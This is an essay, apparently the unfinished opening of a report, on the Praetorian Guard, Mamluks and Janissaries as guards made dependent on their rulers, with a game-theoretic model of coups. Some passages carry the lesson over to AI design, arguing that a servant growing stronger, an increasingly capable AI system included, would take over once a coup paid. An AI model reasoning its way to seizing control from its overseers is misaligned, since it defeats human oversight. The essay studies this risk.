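# Praetorians, Mamluks and Janissaries: guards built to depend on their masters, and what they suggest for AI design

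## The three guards and the problem they were meant to solve

A ruler's guard is an armed body that he pays and keeps close to him. Many rulers filled their guards with relatives, neighbours or the sons of nobles. Others deliberately recruited men who had no support except the ruler. The best-known examples are the Praetorian Guard of the Roman emperors, the slave regiments that served the Abbasid caliphs in Iraq and later the sultans of Egypt, and the Janissaries of the Ottoman Empire. Each protected rulers for generations, and each at some point deposed or killed rulers it protected. Their history also bears on whether an AI system is safer if everything it needs comes from the organisation that trains and runs it.

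### The ruler's problem

A king who needs soldiers can get them from his brothers and cousins, the great landowners, and the chiefs of allied tribes. But these soldiers follow whoever brought them. A chief can take his men home when a campaign goes badly, or lend them to a rival. A brother or cousin is even more dangerous because he can claim the throne himself.

The early Islamic caliphate had most of these problems. History Today's *Masters and Mamluks*, an essay by the historian Adam Ali, describes armies whose men felt bound to their tribe or home region and disliked leaving land and family for distant wars. Four major civil wars broke out in the first two centuries of Islam, and betrayal was common in all of them. In the war of 811–819, between sons of the caliph Harun al-Rashid, the caliph al-Amin's forces abandoned him once the war turned against him. His brother al-Mutasim saw this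 happen, and Ali gives it as one reason why al-Mutasim later rebuilt the army around soldiers he had bought. Petry's *The Mamluk Sultanate* describes a more gradual cause. The Umayyads, the dynasty that ruled until 750, had relied on Arab tribesmen stationed in garrisons. By the time the Abbasids succeeded them, the tribesmen's descendants had largely merged with the local population. The new dynasty had no favoured group to call on, so it turned to men without ties to the original conquerors.

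Egypt's history shows how officers and relatives could threaten a ruler. Saladin arrived there in the 1160s in the service of Nur al-Din, the ruler of Damascus, who had sent officers ostensibly to help Egypt's chief minister. Saladin became sultan and founded his own dynasty, the Ayyubids. He gave strategic garrison towns to members of his family and kept the sultanate in Cairo for himself. By the reign of al-Salih Ayyub, which began in 1240, branches of the family were quarrelling throughout Syria. Al-Salih's troops had betrayed him during his fight for the throne, and according to Ali only his slave soldiers stayed. Once he was sultan, he built his army from such men.

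Augustus, the first Roman emperor, faced a version of the same problem. He had won sole power in civil wars between generals whose legions were loyal to them personally, and the senators who helped him govern came from the same class as those generals.

These rulers wanted guards who would lose everything if their master fell. This report calls the method engineered dependence, an arrangement designed so that a servant's income, status and safety come only from one master. An outside tie is any other source of support, such as kin, land, trade, allies or heirs. The rulers who went furthest tried to cut all of a soldier's outside ties and replace them with support from the palace. Petry explains that slaves in the Abbasid case owed their status and power to whoever had acquired them, so their master could, "in theory", expect them to be loyal.

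Sometimes it worked as intended. Ali quotes the chronicler al-Tabari's account of a scene from the same war of 811–819. An emir, or commander, whose other troops had fled told his slaves and freedmen to save themselves. They answered that he had freed them and made them rich, and that deserting him would be unjust. Then they dismounted, hamstrung their own horses and attacked on foot. Chroniclers often gave brave men good speeches, so the words may be al-Tabari's own, but the scene shows the loyalty a master hoped to get for his money.

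Rulers valued military slaves for their fighting skill as well as their loyalty. Turkish boys from the steppe learned to ride and shoot early, and mounted warriors dominated the battlefields of the period. Ali calls reliability one of many reasons for military slavery. Rulers might have kept buying these soldiers for their archery alone, so the institution's long life is only partial evidence that rulers found them more loyal than the alternatives.

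### The Praetorians, the slave regiments and the Janissaries

Augustus founded the Praetorian Guard around 27 BC (de la Bédoyère 2017). It was the main body of troops in a city that emperors otherwise kept nearly free of soldiers. Tacitus, in *The Annals*, counted nine praetorian cohorts and three city cohorts in AD 23, and described how Sejanus, who commanded the guard for the emperor Tiberius, brought its scattered units together in a single camp. Historians disagree about whether a cohort held five hundred men or a thousand, which would put the nine cohorts at about 4,500 or 9,000 men. Guskov, in *The Size of the Praetorian Cohorts in the First and Second Centuries*, finds a thousand the simplest way to reconcile the sources. A cohort had the internal structure of a five-hundred-man unit, but he explains this as a leftover from the civil wars, when the bodyguard was first put together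 out of legionaries. Bingham's *The Praetorian Guard* (2013) treats the corps as a bodyguard, a symbol of the emperor's power and the military basis of his rule. The guard lasted until 312, when Constantine defeated his rival Maxentius and took Rome. Zosimus, in *New History*, records that Constantine punished very few people after the victory, but abolished the praetorian troops and destroyed their fortresses.

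The slave regiments began with al-Mutasim, caliph from 833 to 842. Before he became caliph, he had assembled a private army, mostly of Turks bought from the Samanids, a dynasty that governed the eastern provinces and raided the steppe for captives. As caliph he removed the old Arab and Iranian troops from the payroll and demoted them to auxiliaries. His Turks replaced them, together with vassals from eastern Iran and mercenaries. Medieval writers disagree widely about how many Turks he had. Many were probably adult fighters, since buying boys and training them for years became standard only later in the century. When the caliphate broke up, its successor dynasties copied its army, and the use of slave soldiers spread as far as Spain and Central Asia.

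The most consequential copy was in Cairo, where al-Salih Ayyub imported more than 1,000 slave soldiers from the Qipchaq steppe, in western Central Asia, as his personal bodyguard and housed them in a garrison on the Nile. A mamluk, literally "one owned" in Arabic, was a soldier bought as a slave and usually freed after his training. The capitalized word refers to the regime that such men founded after al-Salih's death, which ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517. The guard had become the ruling class, and its sultans kept buying mamluks.

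The Janissaries were the infantry of the Ottoman sultan's household. The corps dates from the fourteenth century and grew from a small force into tens of thousands of men. Together with the other household troops, known as "slaves of the Porte", the Janissaries made up the sultan's standing army. The sultan's officials recruited for the corps through the devshirme, a levy of boys from Christian subject families, and picked the brightest for the palace. Most Ottoman viziers, the sultan's ministers, started as boys taken in this levy, according to History Today. Sultan Mahmud II disbanded the corps in 1826.

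Of the three guards, the Praetorians fit the pattern least well. They were free Roman citizens, and Tacitus reports that most of them came from Etruria, Umbria, Latium and the old Roman colonies, long-settled parts of Italy. According to a note in Gibbon's *Decline & Fall*, the emperor Otho flattered them as Italy's own sons and the true youth of Rome. No emperor tried to take away their families, home towns or rights as citizens. Good pay and privileges tied them to their master. The mamluks and the early Janissaries grew up apart from their families, and the mamluks did so in a foreign country. Praetorian revolts therefore show how far money and favour can keep armed men loyal. They are little help in judging what happens when a ruler cuts every other tie, and the evidence for that has to come from Baghdad, Cairo and Istanbul.

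### What the word "slave" leaves out

In most societies that armed their slaves, those slaves had no property, pay or standing, as a modern reader would expect. Sparta took helots, its servile population, to war as light troops, and Rome enlisted slaves after its defeats by Hannibal. These men filled a gap in an emergency and gained little or no standing from it. A mamluk, by contrast, drew a salary from the central treasury. His master often freed him when his training ended, and this manumission left him tied to his former owner as patron. If he did well, he might become cup-bearer, keeper of the royal inkwell or master of the hunt. These posts for senior officers were valuable because they put him in the ruler's company every day. The most successful mamluks held palaces, gold, herds and the income of estates, and bought slave soldiers of their own.

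After they took power in Egypt, the men kept calling themselves mamluks and thought it more honourable to be one than to be a freeborn subject. Petry quotes the North African historian Ibn Khaldun, an admirer of the regime who spent his last years in Cairo. Ibn Khaldun wrote that government buyers bid the price of recruits above their value to strengthen the recruits' loyalty and zeal, rather than to subjugate them.

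The word "slave" exactly describes a boy whom raiders captured or a dealer sold across a frontier, since he had no say in the matter, but it describes a general with a palace very badly. Ali concludes that military slavery does not fit the modern understanding of slavery at all, which goes too far for the boys when they were taken or sold. The privileges were also unequal. African slave soldiers served in large numbers in several of the same states, under different names, and contemporaries ranked them below the mamluks.

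The wealth also matters for the ruler's problem, because a master who gives a commander estates and soldiers of his own is giving him the outside ties he was supposed to lack.

### Why force could not hold the guard

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, an essay of the early 1740s, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why the many obey the few, although the many are always stronger. He reasoned that rulers must depend on what people believe, even under the most despotic governments. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead the mamluks or praetorians who did the driving "like men, by their opinion".

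The weakness of every guard is that the ruler uses it to frighten everyone else and has nobody left to frighten the guard. He can hire a second armed force to watch the first, but then he has to persuade that one to obey him.

By "opinion of interest" Hume meant the sense that government brings a general advantage, together with the belief that the present government is as good as any other that could easily be set up. He thought a government is very secure when the people who hold the force share this opinion. But the opinion is likely to be harder to sustain among guards in the capital than among farmers in the provinces, who cannot easily set up another government. Several thousand armed men in the capital can quickly install a different emperor, so the present one has to look better to them than every candidate within reach.

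Pay alone does not explain why a guard obeys its ruler. Hume, writing about governments in general, granted that the prospect of reward can strengthen a ruler's hold on particular people. But he argued that it cannot create the ruler's authority, because people look for rewards only from someone whose power they already believe in, or at least expect. Fear has the same limit, since a tyrant is one man and can do little by his own strength. Explaining a guard's obedience by its pay is therefore circular. The emperor pays his soldiers out of taxes, which he can collect partly because the soldiers stand behind him, so once they doubt him, they also have reason to doubt that he will be able to pay them.

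Hume mentioned guards in a single sentence and examined no cases. He did allow for another kind of opinion, the "opinion of right", which includes people's attachment to a government because it is old. That attachment might keep a guard loyal against its own interest, and the Ottomans come closest to a test of this. Ali calls them the exception among the states that used military slaves, because their army was loyal to the dynasty rather than to one sultan. Elsewhere, slave soldiers' loyalty often ended with the master who had raised them, and a new ruler who managed to establish himself commonly purged his predecessor's men and bought his own.

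### Leaving, taking over and reversal

A guard that no longer wants to serve can seize its master's position, or it can leave to work for another employer or live independently somewhere else.

Alp Tegin, a Turkish slave of the Samanids, rose so high that his prince grew alarmed, stripped him of rank and possessions, and in 962 sent an army to arrest him. Alp Tegin beat the army, left with slave soldiers of his own and conquered Ghazna, in modern Afghanistan. The Samanids kept their throne, although the empire that he and his successors built there later took over their lands. The Abbasid caliphate sent Ahmad ibn Tulun, a member of its Turkish guard, to Egypt as governor in 868. He took control of the treasury and raised an army loyal to himself. The caliph kept his throne but lost Egypt to ibn Tulun's family until 905.

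Al-Salih's heir, Turanshah, planned to replace the officers of al-Salih's mamluks with his own men. The mamluks killed him and founded their own regime. Ali notes that they did this rather than return to their homelands.

Making a guard depend on his master mainly makes it harder for him to leave. The master ensures that he has no kin, land or patron elsewhere, so he has nowhere to go, but this does not make it harder for him to seize the palace.

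Reversal here means the point at which a guard gains power over its ruler, and it takes two forms. In the first, the guard decides who rules, but the ruler still comes from outside its ranks, as when the Praetorians picked emperors and the Janissaries removed sultans. In the second, the guard itself rules, as the Mamluks did in Egypt after 1250. Petry makes much the same distinction when he writes that a military monopoly led slave soldiers to political manipulation at high levels and at times to outright control. He also describes rulers who survived only as figureheads, masking the actual supremacy of their own slaves. These cases belong to the second form.

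## How rulers made their guards dependent

The Mamluk sultans of Egypt controlled almost every stage of a guardsman's life, from his purchase to his sons' inheritance. The Ottoman sultans controlled nearly as much, although they took boys from their own subjects instead of buying them abroad. Roman emperors did little more than pay their guards well and station them close by.

### How a boy became a mamluk

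Islamic law forbade enslaving free Muslims and the Christians and Jews who lived under a Muslim ruler's protection, so a sultan who wanted slave soldiers had to get them from outside the Muslim world. Most of Egypt's came from Central Asia and the Black Sea region. Merchants brought them to Cairo in batches. According to Ibn Khaldun, whom Petry quotes, government buyers inspected each batch and chose boys based on what they knew about the boys' tribes.

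Pipes (2000) reports in *Military Slaves* that buyers took boys as old as seventeen but preferred them at about twelve, when they had learned some of their people's fighting skills but were still young enough to mould. He ranks youth above talent, noble birth and foreign origin, because the training worked best on the young. Foreign birth also helped, since a boy who did not know the local language could make few friends outside his master's household. Buyers paid heavily for the best recruits. The sultan Qalawun (r. 1279–1290) supposedly got his nickname al-Alfi, from the Arabic *alf* ("thousand"), because a master once paid a thousand dinars for him.

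In *The Training of Mamluks*, a passage from his early fifteenth-century book on Cairo's buildings, the Egyptian scholar al-Maqrīzī describes how the sultan had new mamluks trained. The sultan sent each new boy to the barracks of the boy's own people and put a eunuch in charge of him. A teacher came every day to teach the Quran, writing, prayer and religious law. Boys learned archery and the lance only when they reached maturity. No soldier or commander dared to speak to the trainees while they were riding out to practise. Eunuchs and barrack heads watched their movements and severely punished any breach of the rules.

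Under Qalawun the trainees never left the barracks. His son Khalil let them go into the city by day, but they had to sleep in the citadel. Another son, al-Nasir Muhammad, allowed one trip a week to the bathhouse, escorted by eunuchs. Boys who lived like this had little chance of finding a wife, a trade or a patron in Cairo. Qalawun fed them well and made sure they knew they owed it to him. He often came to the courtyard at mealtimes, inspected the meat himself and rebuked the steward if it was bad. He said that other kings left wealth or land to be remembered by, but he had built walls and fortresses, meaning the mamluks.

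Al-Maqrīzī thought the mamluks of his own time had lost the discipline he described. He blamed the sultan Barquq, who after regaining his throne in 1390 let them live in the city and marry, and Barquq's son Faraj, under whom the meat ration shrank until breakfast was mostly beans. He therefore had a motive to exaggerate how strict the old barracks had been.

When the training ended, the sultan freed the young man and gave him a post. Most mamluks lived on pay and rations, but a commander, or amir, received an iqta, the right to the revenue of a piece of land in return for military service. The sultan could take the iqta away, and it returned to him when the commander died. Commanders spent much of this revenue on mamluks of their own, who depended on them rather than on the sultan.

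A mamluk's sons were free-born Muslims who grew up in Cairo with a family and the local language, and in principle they could not inherit their father's rank or his iqta. If they served at all, it was usually in the less prestigious auxiliary troops. Excluding them meant that each generation of the elite consisted of newly bought foreigners. The rule had two large exceptions. Qalawun's descendants occupied the throne for most of the century after his death, often as figureheads. Yosef (2012), in *Mamluks and Their Relatives in the Period of the Mamluk Sultanate (1250–1517)*, also shows that the sons of a sultan's favourites had a good chance of becoming commanders.

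### The Ottoman levy

In October 1603 a Janissary officer arrived in Bursa, in north-western Anatolia, with an order to collect Christian boys. Fathers in the district had to bring him every son aged fifteen to twenty. Over the following months, his party and three others took 2,604 boys from Anatolia, Albania, Bosnia and the southern Balkans. Recruiters had once preferred younger boys. Issendai's *Janissaries' Names*, a personal research page, gives their ages as twelve to fifteen in the 1490s, while 85 per cent of the boys taken in 1603–04 were between sixteen and twenty.

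Ottoman recruiting officers had orders to take one boy from every forty households, but not to take only sons or any boy who was married, knew a trade or had already visited Istanbul. A wife or a trade gave a recruit something to fall back on, and officials thought a boy who had seen the capital would be too knowing to obey. They also refused orphans, even though orphans had the fewest ties, because they considered them greedy and badly brought up. The Ottomans seem to have wanted boys who had learned obedience in a family, and then to have separated them from it.

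Officers did not always follow the recruitment rules. Near Biga, west of Bursa, thirty-five villages gave one boy each, but the village of Filedar gave thirty-three. Some of the Filedar boys had plague scars on their faces, so the officers may have been taking orphans after an epidemic.

The officers sent the boys to Istanbul in groups of 100 to 150. Radushev's *“Peasant” Janissaries?* quotes a law of Sultan Bayezid II (ruled 1481–1512) that had already set this size. The boys wore red clothes and pointed red hats, which made runaways easy to spot, and their families had to pay for the clothes and the journey. The recruiting officer kept a register of names and descriptions, and a duplicate travelled with the boys so that nobody could swap one for another on the road. In 1603 the guards had orders not to camp twice in the same place and not to accept food from villagers.

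Christian households in Istanbul fed the boys for the first few days. The commander of the Janissaries then checked them for physical defects, and they were circumcised as converts to Islam. The most promising went to palace schools. According to Morrison's *Devshirme System*, they studied subjects including Arabic, Persian, Turkish, mathematics, calligraphy, religion, horsemanship and weapons, and a series of examinations sorted the students.

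Officials hired the rest out to Turkish farmers for three to eight years, to work the land and learn the language and Muslim customs. They sent boys from the Balkans to Anatolia and boys from Anatolia to the Balkans, so that runaways would be far from home. An inspector visited every year. If a boy died, his host had to register the death in court and prove its cause. After leaving the farm, the boys laboured in Istanbul for several years before joining the corps, so a boy taken at sixteen might be in his mid-twenties when he became a Janissary.

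A Janissary lived in barracks and received cash wages from the sultan's treasury every three months. Under the early rules he could not marry while he served, so he had no legitimate children to provide for. These rules later broke down. Yılmaz found in *Les rôles économiques et sociales des Janissaires dans une ville ottomane* that Janissaries and artisans moved in and out of each other's occupations in seventeenth-century Istanbul.

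### What tied the Praetorians

Augustus adapted the Praetorian Guard from a republican institution, according to Bingham's *The praetorian guard in the political and social life of Julio-Claudian Rome*. Its men came from the citizen population of Italy and had homes to go back to. They differed from other soldiers mainly in their terms of service. World History Encyclopedia's *Praetorian Guard* puts their pay at more than three times a legionary's, which matches the figures in Tacitus. He reports that in AD 14 a soldier stirring up a mutiny on the Danube frontier complained that legionaries risked their lives for ten asses a day, while Praetorians got two denarii, or thirty-two asses, and went home after sixteen years. Legionaries served for at least twenty.

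Augustus left each guardsman 1,000 sesterces in his will and each legionary 300. Later emperors added cash gifts, above all when they came to power, and Vespasian made the land that guardsmen received on retirement tax-free. Like every Roman soldier, a guardsman swore loyalty to the emperor when he enlisted and renewed the oath each January. From Augustus's time until the end of the second century, no Roman soldier could legally marry while serving. A guardsman could own property throughout his service and leave it to whomever he chose.

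According to UNRV's *The Emperor's Personal Guards*, Augustus kept only three of the nine Praetorian cohorts in Rome and spread the other six around Italy. The men on duty in the city carried swords but wore togas to look less like an occupying army. All this made Praetorians grateful for their jobs, but they didn't need them to survive.

The table shows how each system treated five kinds of outside tie. It gives the rules as rulers intended them and leaves out the exceptions.

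| Outside tie | Mamluks in Egypt | Early Janissaries | Praetorians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin | Cut: merchants sold boys from abroad, and trainees slept in the citadel | Cut: officers took boys from their families and sent them to the other side of the empire | Kept: guardsmen came from Italy and could go home after sixteen years |
| Land | Limited: an iqta gave revenue without ownership and returned to the sultan | Limited: the post came with wages and no land, although senior servants of the sultan could own some | Kept: guardsmen could own land, and emperors gave them more at discharge |
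| Independent income | Largely cut: pay, rations and iqta all came from the sultan or a commander | Cut: recruiters refused boys with a trade, and wages came from the treasury | Kept, but a guardsman's pay was hard to match elsewhere |
| Legal status | Slave until the end of training, then a freedman with his old master as patron | *Kul*, a servant of the sultan, which historians do not all translate as "slave" | Free citizen under oath to the emperor |
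| Heirs | Cut in principle: sons could not inherit rank or iqta | Cut: no marriage during service | Delayed: no legal marriage during service, but full freedom to make a will |

### Why rulers wanted enslaved foreigners

Nizam al-Mulk, chief minister of the Seljuk sultans in eleventh-century Iran, quoted a verse: "One obedient slave is better than three hundred sons" (epigraph to Pipes 1981, *Slave Soldiers and Islam*). The poet reasoned that sons want their father dead, while a slave wants his master to be glorious. Historians mostly agree that rulers thought this way, but they disagree about whether it is enough to explain why military slavery appeared where and when it did.

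Most accounts of mamluk loyalty start from the historian David Ayalon's model, which Yosef summarises. A mamluk was loyal to the master who bought and freed him, and to the other mamluks of the same master, a bond called khushdashiyya. The master took the place of the boy's lost father, and the other recruits took the place of brothers. The elite lasted for one generation, because commanders did not pass status, privileges or property to their sons. Christ, Sänger and Carr (2022) suggest in *Military Diasporas* that the Abbasid caliphs had a similar motive, since they wanted to escape the influence of their own entourage by relying on troops who depended directly on the caliph himself.

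Pipes argues that the advantages of slave soldiers are not enough to explain the institution, because Christian, Chinese and Indian rulers hardly ever adopted it. He counts about 150 Muslim dynasties in which slaves formed an important part of the army. In a list of seventeen leading dynasties, only the Umayyads had no military slaves, and they came before the system existed. He attributes the system's concentration in Muslim states to their rulers' tendency to recruit from outside the majority population.

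Pipes tentatively suggests that Muslim rulers turned to slave soldiers because ordinary Muslims had withdrawn from the armies. Ordinary Muslims felt loyal to the whole community of Islam or to their village and kin, and had little respect for rulers who had broken up that community and fought other Muslims. The rulers then had to find soldiers elsewhere, by allying with foreign peoples, hiring mercenaries or buying slaves. Slaves were easier to get, and rulers could get them as children and train them to be loyal.

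Like Pipes, the historian Patricia Crone blamed a failure of legitimacy, but among the elite rather than the farmers. In her account, the religious scholars who worked out Islamic law modelled good government on the small tribal community of Muhammad's Medina, a standard no settled empire could meet. The Abbasids tried and failed to build an aristocracy of loyal servants. Without committed public supporters, the caliphs had to rely on their private dependants, who were at first freed clients and later slaves.

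Pipes's claim that the system was uniquely Muslim is open to objection. Many of his 150 dynasties copied the Abbasids or each other, so they are not independent evidence. One successful court could have invented military slavery for local reasons, and its heirs could then have spread it across the Muslim world. The system also appeared outside that world. Between 1795 and 1808 the British army bought some 13,000 enslaved Africans for its West India Regiments and trained them as regular infantry, which meets Pipes's three criteria of systematic purchase, organised training and professional employment. That episode was short, however, and Pipes's weaker claim, made in places, that slaves fought as professionals "almost only" in Muslim countries still stands.

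Pipes's method also assumes part of its conclusion. The sources before 1250 are so poor that Ayalon gave up on describing the system in those centuries. Pipes instead assumes that wherever slave soldiers dominated an army, a system for acquiring and training them must have existed for at least thirty years. The Abbasid evidence fits this assumption poorly. Pipes says slave soldiers dominated the caliph's army and government by the middle of the ninth century. But many of al-Mutasim's Turks were probably adult fighters when he bought them, and the first training programme Pipes lists as known to exist belongs to al-Mutadid, who became caliph in 892. The Turks may well have become powerful without years of barracks training.

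Al-Mutasim's case also counts against the idea that Muslims had withdrawn from military service. He struck Arab and Iranian soldiers off his payroll to make room for the Turks, so he still had Muslim subjects who were willing to serve but did not want them. This fits better with the economist Eric Chaney's suggestion, which Pipes reports on his website, that rulers built slave armies to avoid having to share power with their subjects as European kings did. Later Ottoman evidence points the same way. In the levy of 1603–04, the officers took 410 Muslim boys and only 82 Christians from Bosnia, under an old special permission, for service in the palace gardens. Officials elsewhere warned recruiters against accepting unqualified young men who wanted to get in.

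If rulers had been short of volunteers, we could learn little from military slavery about whether dependence made soldiers more loyal, because they would have bought whatever troops they could find. But at least al-Mutasim, who founded the system, seems to have chosen it deliberately.

### Relatives and runaways

Some boys remembered where they came from. In 1567 some Ottoman recruits fled the port of Bandırma and hid on islands in the Sea of Marmara, where Christian villagers protected them. In 1626 officials listed 404 missing novices. Some who had finished their years on Turkish farms returned to their villages and to Christianity, and the government ordered the governor of Aksaray, in central Anatolia, to have them killed.

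Even men who did well sometimes stayed attached to their origins for decades. The grand vizier Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, who had been taken in the levy as a boy, restored the Serbian patriarchate. In 1589 a thirty-seven-year-old Greek who had served as a Janissary in Cyprus, Tunis and Persia went to the Inquisition at Messina and declared that he had never forgotten his Christian origins. He had good reason to tell the inquisitors this, so his statement alone is weak evidence of what he had felt as a Janissary.

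The evidence for the mamluks comes from their highest ranks. *Sending Home for Mom and Dad* (Broadbridge, 2011) collects cases of commanders who found the families they had left behind, brought them to Egypt and gave the men jobs. One of them, Salar, had become a mamluk after a battle in Anatolia in 1277. By 1304 he was one of the two men who ran the sultanate in the name of the young al-Nasir Muhammad. He secretly sent messengers into enemy territory to find his relatives, and that year his mother and two brothers arrived, along with some 200 other Mongol men and their families. Salar built his mother a house and had his brothers made commanders of the second rank.

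Salar's brothers were soon useful to him. When the sultan tried to rebel against his two guardians in 1307–08, all three brothers waited with the armed men outside the citadel, and one of them, Samuk, shot an arrow that hit the frame of the window where the sultan was sitting. Two years later Salar put Samuk in joint command of a force he sent after men who had defected to the sultan. The sultan won, and Salar starved to death in prison. Two of his brothers spent about five years in jail.

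Barquq's family did better. He had taken control of the sultanate by 1380, two years before he made himself sultan, and he sent to Circassia, in the north-western Caucasus, for all the relatives he could find. The slave merchant who had brought him to Egypt escorted them. Barquq met his elderly father outside Cairo with the whole army in its finest dress, and seated him above the commanders. His nephew Baybars later became commander-in-chief, and another young relative, Sudun, became governor of Syria, though such posts normally went to men who had been mamluks.

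Yosef argues that Barquq made such a show of meeting his father because mamluks saw the loss of their families as the mark of a slave, and a man who recovered his family had stopped being one. They met at a place where, according to a historian close to Barquq, the biblical Joseph had met Jacob in Egypt. Joseph too was a foreigner whose family had lost him to slavery, and a chronicler had also compared Salar to him when Salar's relatives arrived. Yosef's argument goes against the common picture of a mamluk elite proud of its slave origin. In his view, only a favoured few who had shed the signs of slavery belonged to the elite at all.

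Broadbridge argues that any successful mamluk could send for his family and that many did. Yosef counts ten commanders who brought in relatives before 1382, all of whom had married into Qalawun's family, usually at a young age and before their relatives came. He thinks only the sultan could permit relatives to come. For some of the ten he has to infer the order of events. For example, he can date Yalbugha al-Yahyawi's marriage only to before 1340, but Yalbugha's relatives had arrived by 1338. Marriage into the dynasty and permission to bring relatives were both signs of the sultan's favour, so one need not have led to the other. But ten known cases in more than 130 years is very few for an elite that constantly bought new men, which supports Yosef's view.

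After 1382, most sultans were former slaves from Circassia. Barquq, Barsbay and Qaytbay imported many of their relatives, while several others brought none. Merchants also began to sell members of one family together or one after another. Barquq bought the future sultan Inal along with his elder brother, and bought the future sultan Jaqmaq when he already owned Jaqmaq's brother. These boys had relatives with them from the day they entered the barracks, although the system was designed to separate recruits from their families.

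The evidence has gaps that more research may not fill. Chroniclers wrote about commanders, so nobody knows how many ordinary mamluks tried to find their parents. The Arabic word for "brother" could also mean a comrade from the same household, and Broadbridge warns that it is often hard to tell which a chronicler meant. Most of the relatives whom mamluks brought over had modest careers. They owed their posts to the mamluk who had brought them and usually lost favor when he did, so they depended on him much as he had once depended on the sultan.

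The known cases show that separation from kin was weakest among the men who had risen highest. A trainee could not spend a night outside the citadel, while a governor could send letters abroad and appoint his father to a command. Yalbugha, a favourite whom al-Nasir Muhammad had once personally nursed through an illness, was governor of Syria when he rebelled against a later sultan in 1347. He fled with his father and brothers towards the Chobanids, a Mongol dynasty in north-western Iran and the southern Caucasus. Broadbridge thinks the family may have come from that region, and that Yalbugha may have been in touch with its rulers since their ambassador passed through his province four years earlier. Bedouin harried him on the road, Syrian troops caught up with him, and he died before reaching Cairo.

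## Why a guard with nowhere else to go can still take over

Yalbugha fled towards the Chobanids because he had some reason to expect a welcome there. A mamluk with no relatives or contacts abroad had no such refuge, but he could still seize his master's place. A guard serves willingly only if he prefers serving to both leaving and taking over. Cutting his outside ties lowers what he gains by leaving, perhaps to nothing. The appeal of taking over depends on how much he values the throne, how likely he is to win it and what would happen to him if he failed.

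Isolation can indirectly discourage a takeover. A guard with relatives in the provinces might hide among them after a failed coup, or call on them for men. For a guard without such relatives, failure is worse and success is a little less likely. But this deters the most dangerous guards least, because men who expect to win care less about where they could hide.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In the usual version, a ruler with more dangerous enemies needs a stronger army and so runs a greater risk of a coup. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) built a small mathematical model of this argument and concluded that it overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power also inherits the old ruler's enemies. After Mali's army overthrew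 the president in March 2012, the new rulers still had to fight the same Tuareg rebels.

The model has two players, a ruler and a general, and the general can stand for the commander of a guard. Five quantities describe their situation:

- θ (theta) is the general's competence. The ruler's own competence is set at 1.
- m is the military resources that the ruler gives the general. The ruler keeps a separate defence of size 1 against coups.
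- b is the benefit the general gets from the existing order, on a scale where 0 means having nothing, for example because he is dead or in prison, and 1 means being the ruler.
- c is what a coup costs the general, whether or not it succeeds.
- T is the size of the threat from outside the government, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion at home.

The chance of winning a fight depends on the relative strength of the two sides. A general of competence θ with resources m beats an opponent with resources m₂ with probability

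θm / (θm + m₂).

The general's competence and resources matter only through their product, θm, which can be called his strength. Against the ruler's defence of size 1, he has an even chance of winning at strength 1 and a three in four chance at strength 3.

The ruler first chooses a general and decides how much to give him. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Finally, the outside threat arrives, and whoever is in charge has to defeat it. A loyal general receives b if he defeats the threat and nothing if he loses. A general who rebels receives the full prize of 1 only if he defeats the ruler and then the outside threat. Either way, c is subtracted from his payoff.

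The general in McMahon and Slantchev's model is the kind of guard that the sultans tried to create. He has no land, kin or second employer to fall back on, and he gets nothing if his coup fails or his side loses to the outside enemy. The model gives a rough idea of how much loyalty a ruler can expect after cutting all of a guard's outside ties.

### When the general stays loyal

Serving is worth

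b × θm/(θm + T),

which is his benefit multiplied by his chance of surviving the outside threat. A coup is worth

θm/(θm + 1) × θm/(θm + T) − c,

which is his chance of beating the ruler, multiplied by his chance of then surviving the outside threat, minus the cost. He stays loyal if serving is worth at least as much as a coup. Rearranging gives

c ≥ [θm/(θm + 1) − b] × θm/(θm + T).

The left side is the cost of the coup. The square bracket on the right is what he stands to gain by it, and the last fraction is his chance of living to enjoy the gain. A larger outside threat shrinks that chance but leaves the cost as it was, so a big enough threat makes the coup a bad bargain. Solving for T gives McMahon and Slantchev's condition for loyalty:

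T ≥ (θm/c) × [θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)].

If the right side is zero or negative, the general is loyal whatever the outside threat. If it is positive, he is loyal only if the threat is at least that large.

Suppose the general's benefit, b, is 0.4 and a coup costs him c = 0.1. At strength 1, his chance of beating the ruler is 0.5, which equals b + c, so he stays loyal without an outside threat. At strength 3, his chance is 0.75, and he stays loyal only if the country faces an enemy of strength at least 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, or two and a half times his own. At strength 6, the enemy's strength must be at least about 21.4.

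The ruler can regain the loyalty of the general at strength 3 by raising the general's benefit from 0.4 to 0.65, which brings the required threat back to zero. But if the general then grows to strength 6, 0.65 is no longer enough.

| General's strength (θm) | Chance of beating the ruler | Threat needed if b = 0.4 | Threat needed if b = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 7.5 | 0 |
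| 6 | 86% | 21.4 | 6.4 |

Privileges that kept a weak guard loyal therefore fail to keep a strong one loyal. When there is no outside threat and being ruler is worth 1, a general whose coup would cost 0.1 needs a benefit of 0.65 to stay loyal at strength 3 and about 0.76 at strength 6. As his strength grows without limit, the benefit he needs approaches 0.9, which is nearly everything that being ruler is worth. McMahon and Slantchev assume that no general gets that much, because in their model a general's benefit and the cost of his coup always add up to less than 1. Every general in the model would therefore rebel if he were strong enough and the outside threat were small enough. The same would hold for any servant who weighed his options this way as his strength grew, including an AI system that was becoming more capable.

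The general's strength also depends on where his soldiers are stationed. A few thousand men who sleep next to the palace have a better chance against the ruler's defences than the same men on a distant frontier. Rulers did not always control how strong their guards were. Mamluk commanders spent the revenue from their iqtas on soldiers of their own, so a sultan who rewarded a commander to keep him loyal often made him stronger too. McMahon and Slantchev treat rewards and strength separately because salaries and pensions do not make an army fight better, but a reward that pays for soldiers does.

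An outside enemy discourages a coup only if the coup is costly. With b = 0.4 and strength 3, lowering the cost from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the threat needed to prevent a coup from 7.5 to 102. If a coup cost nothing, no threat would be large enough, because it would reduce the value of serving and of rebelling in the same proportion. A palace guard may be close to that case, because its men are already at the door and don't have to march on the capital to reach the ruler.

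### What happens when the ruler closes the exit

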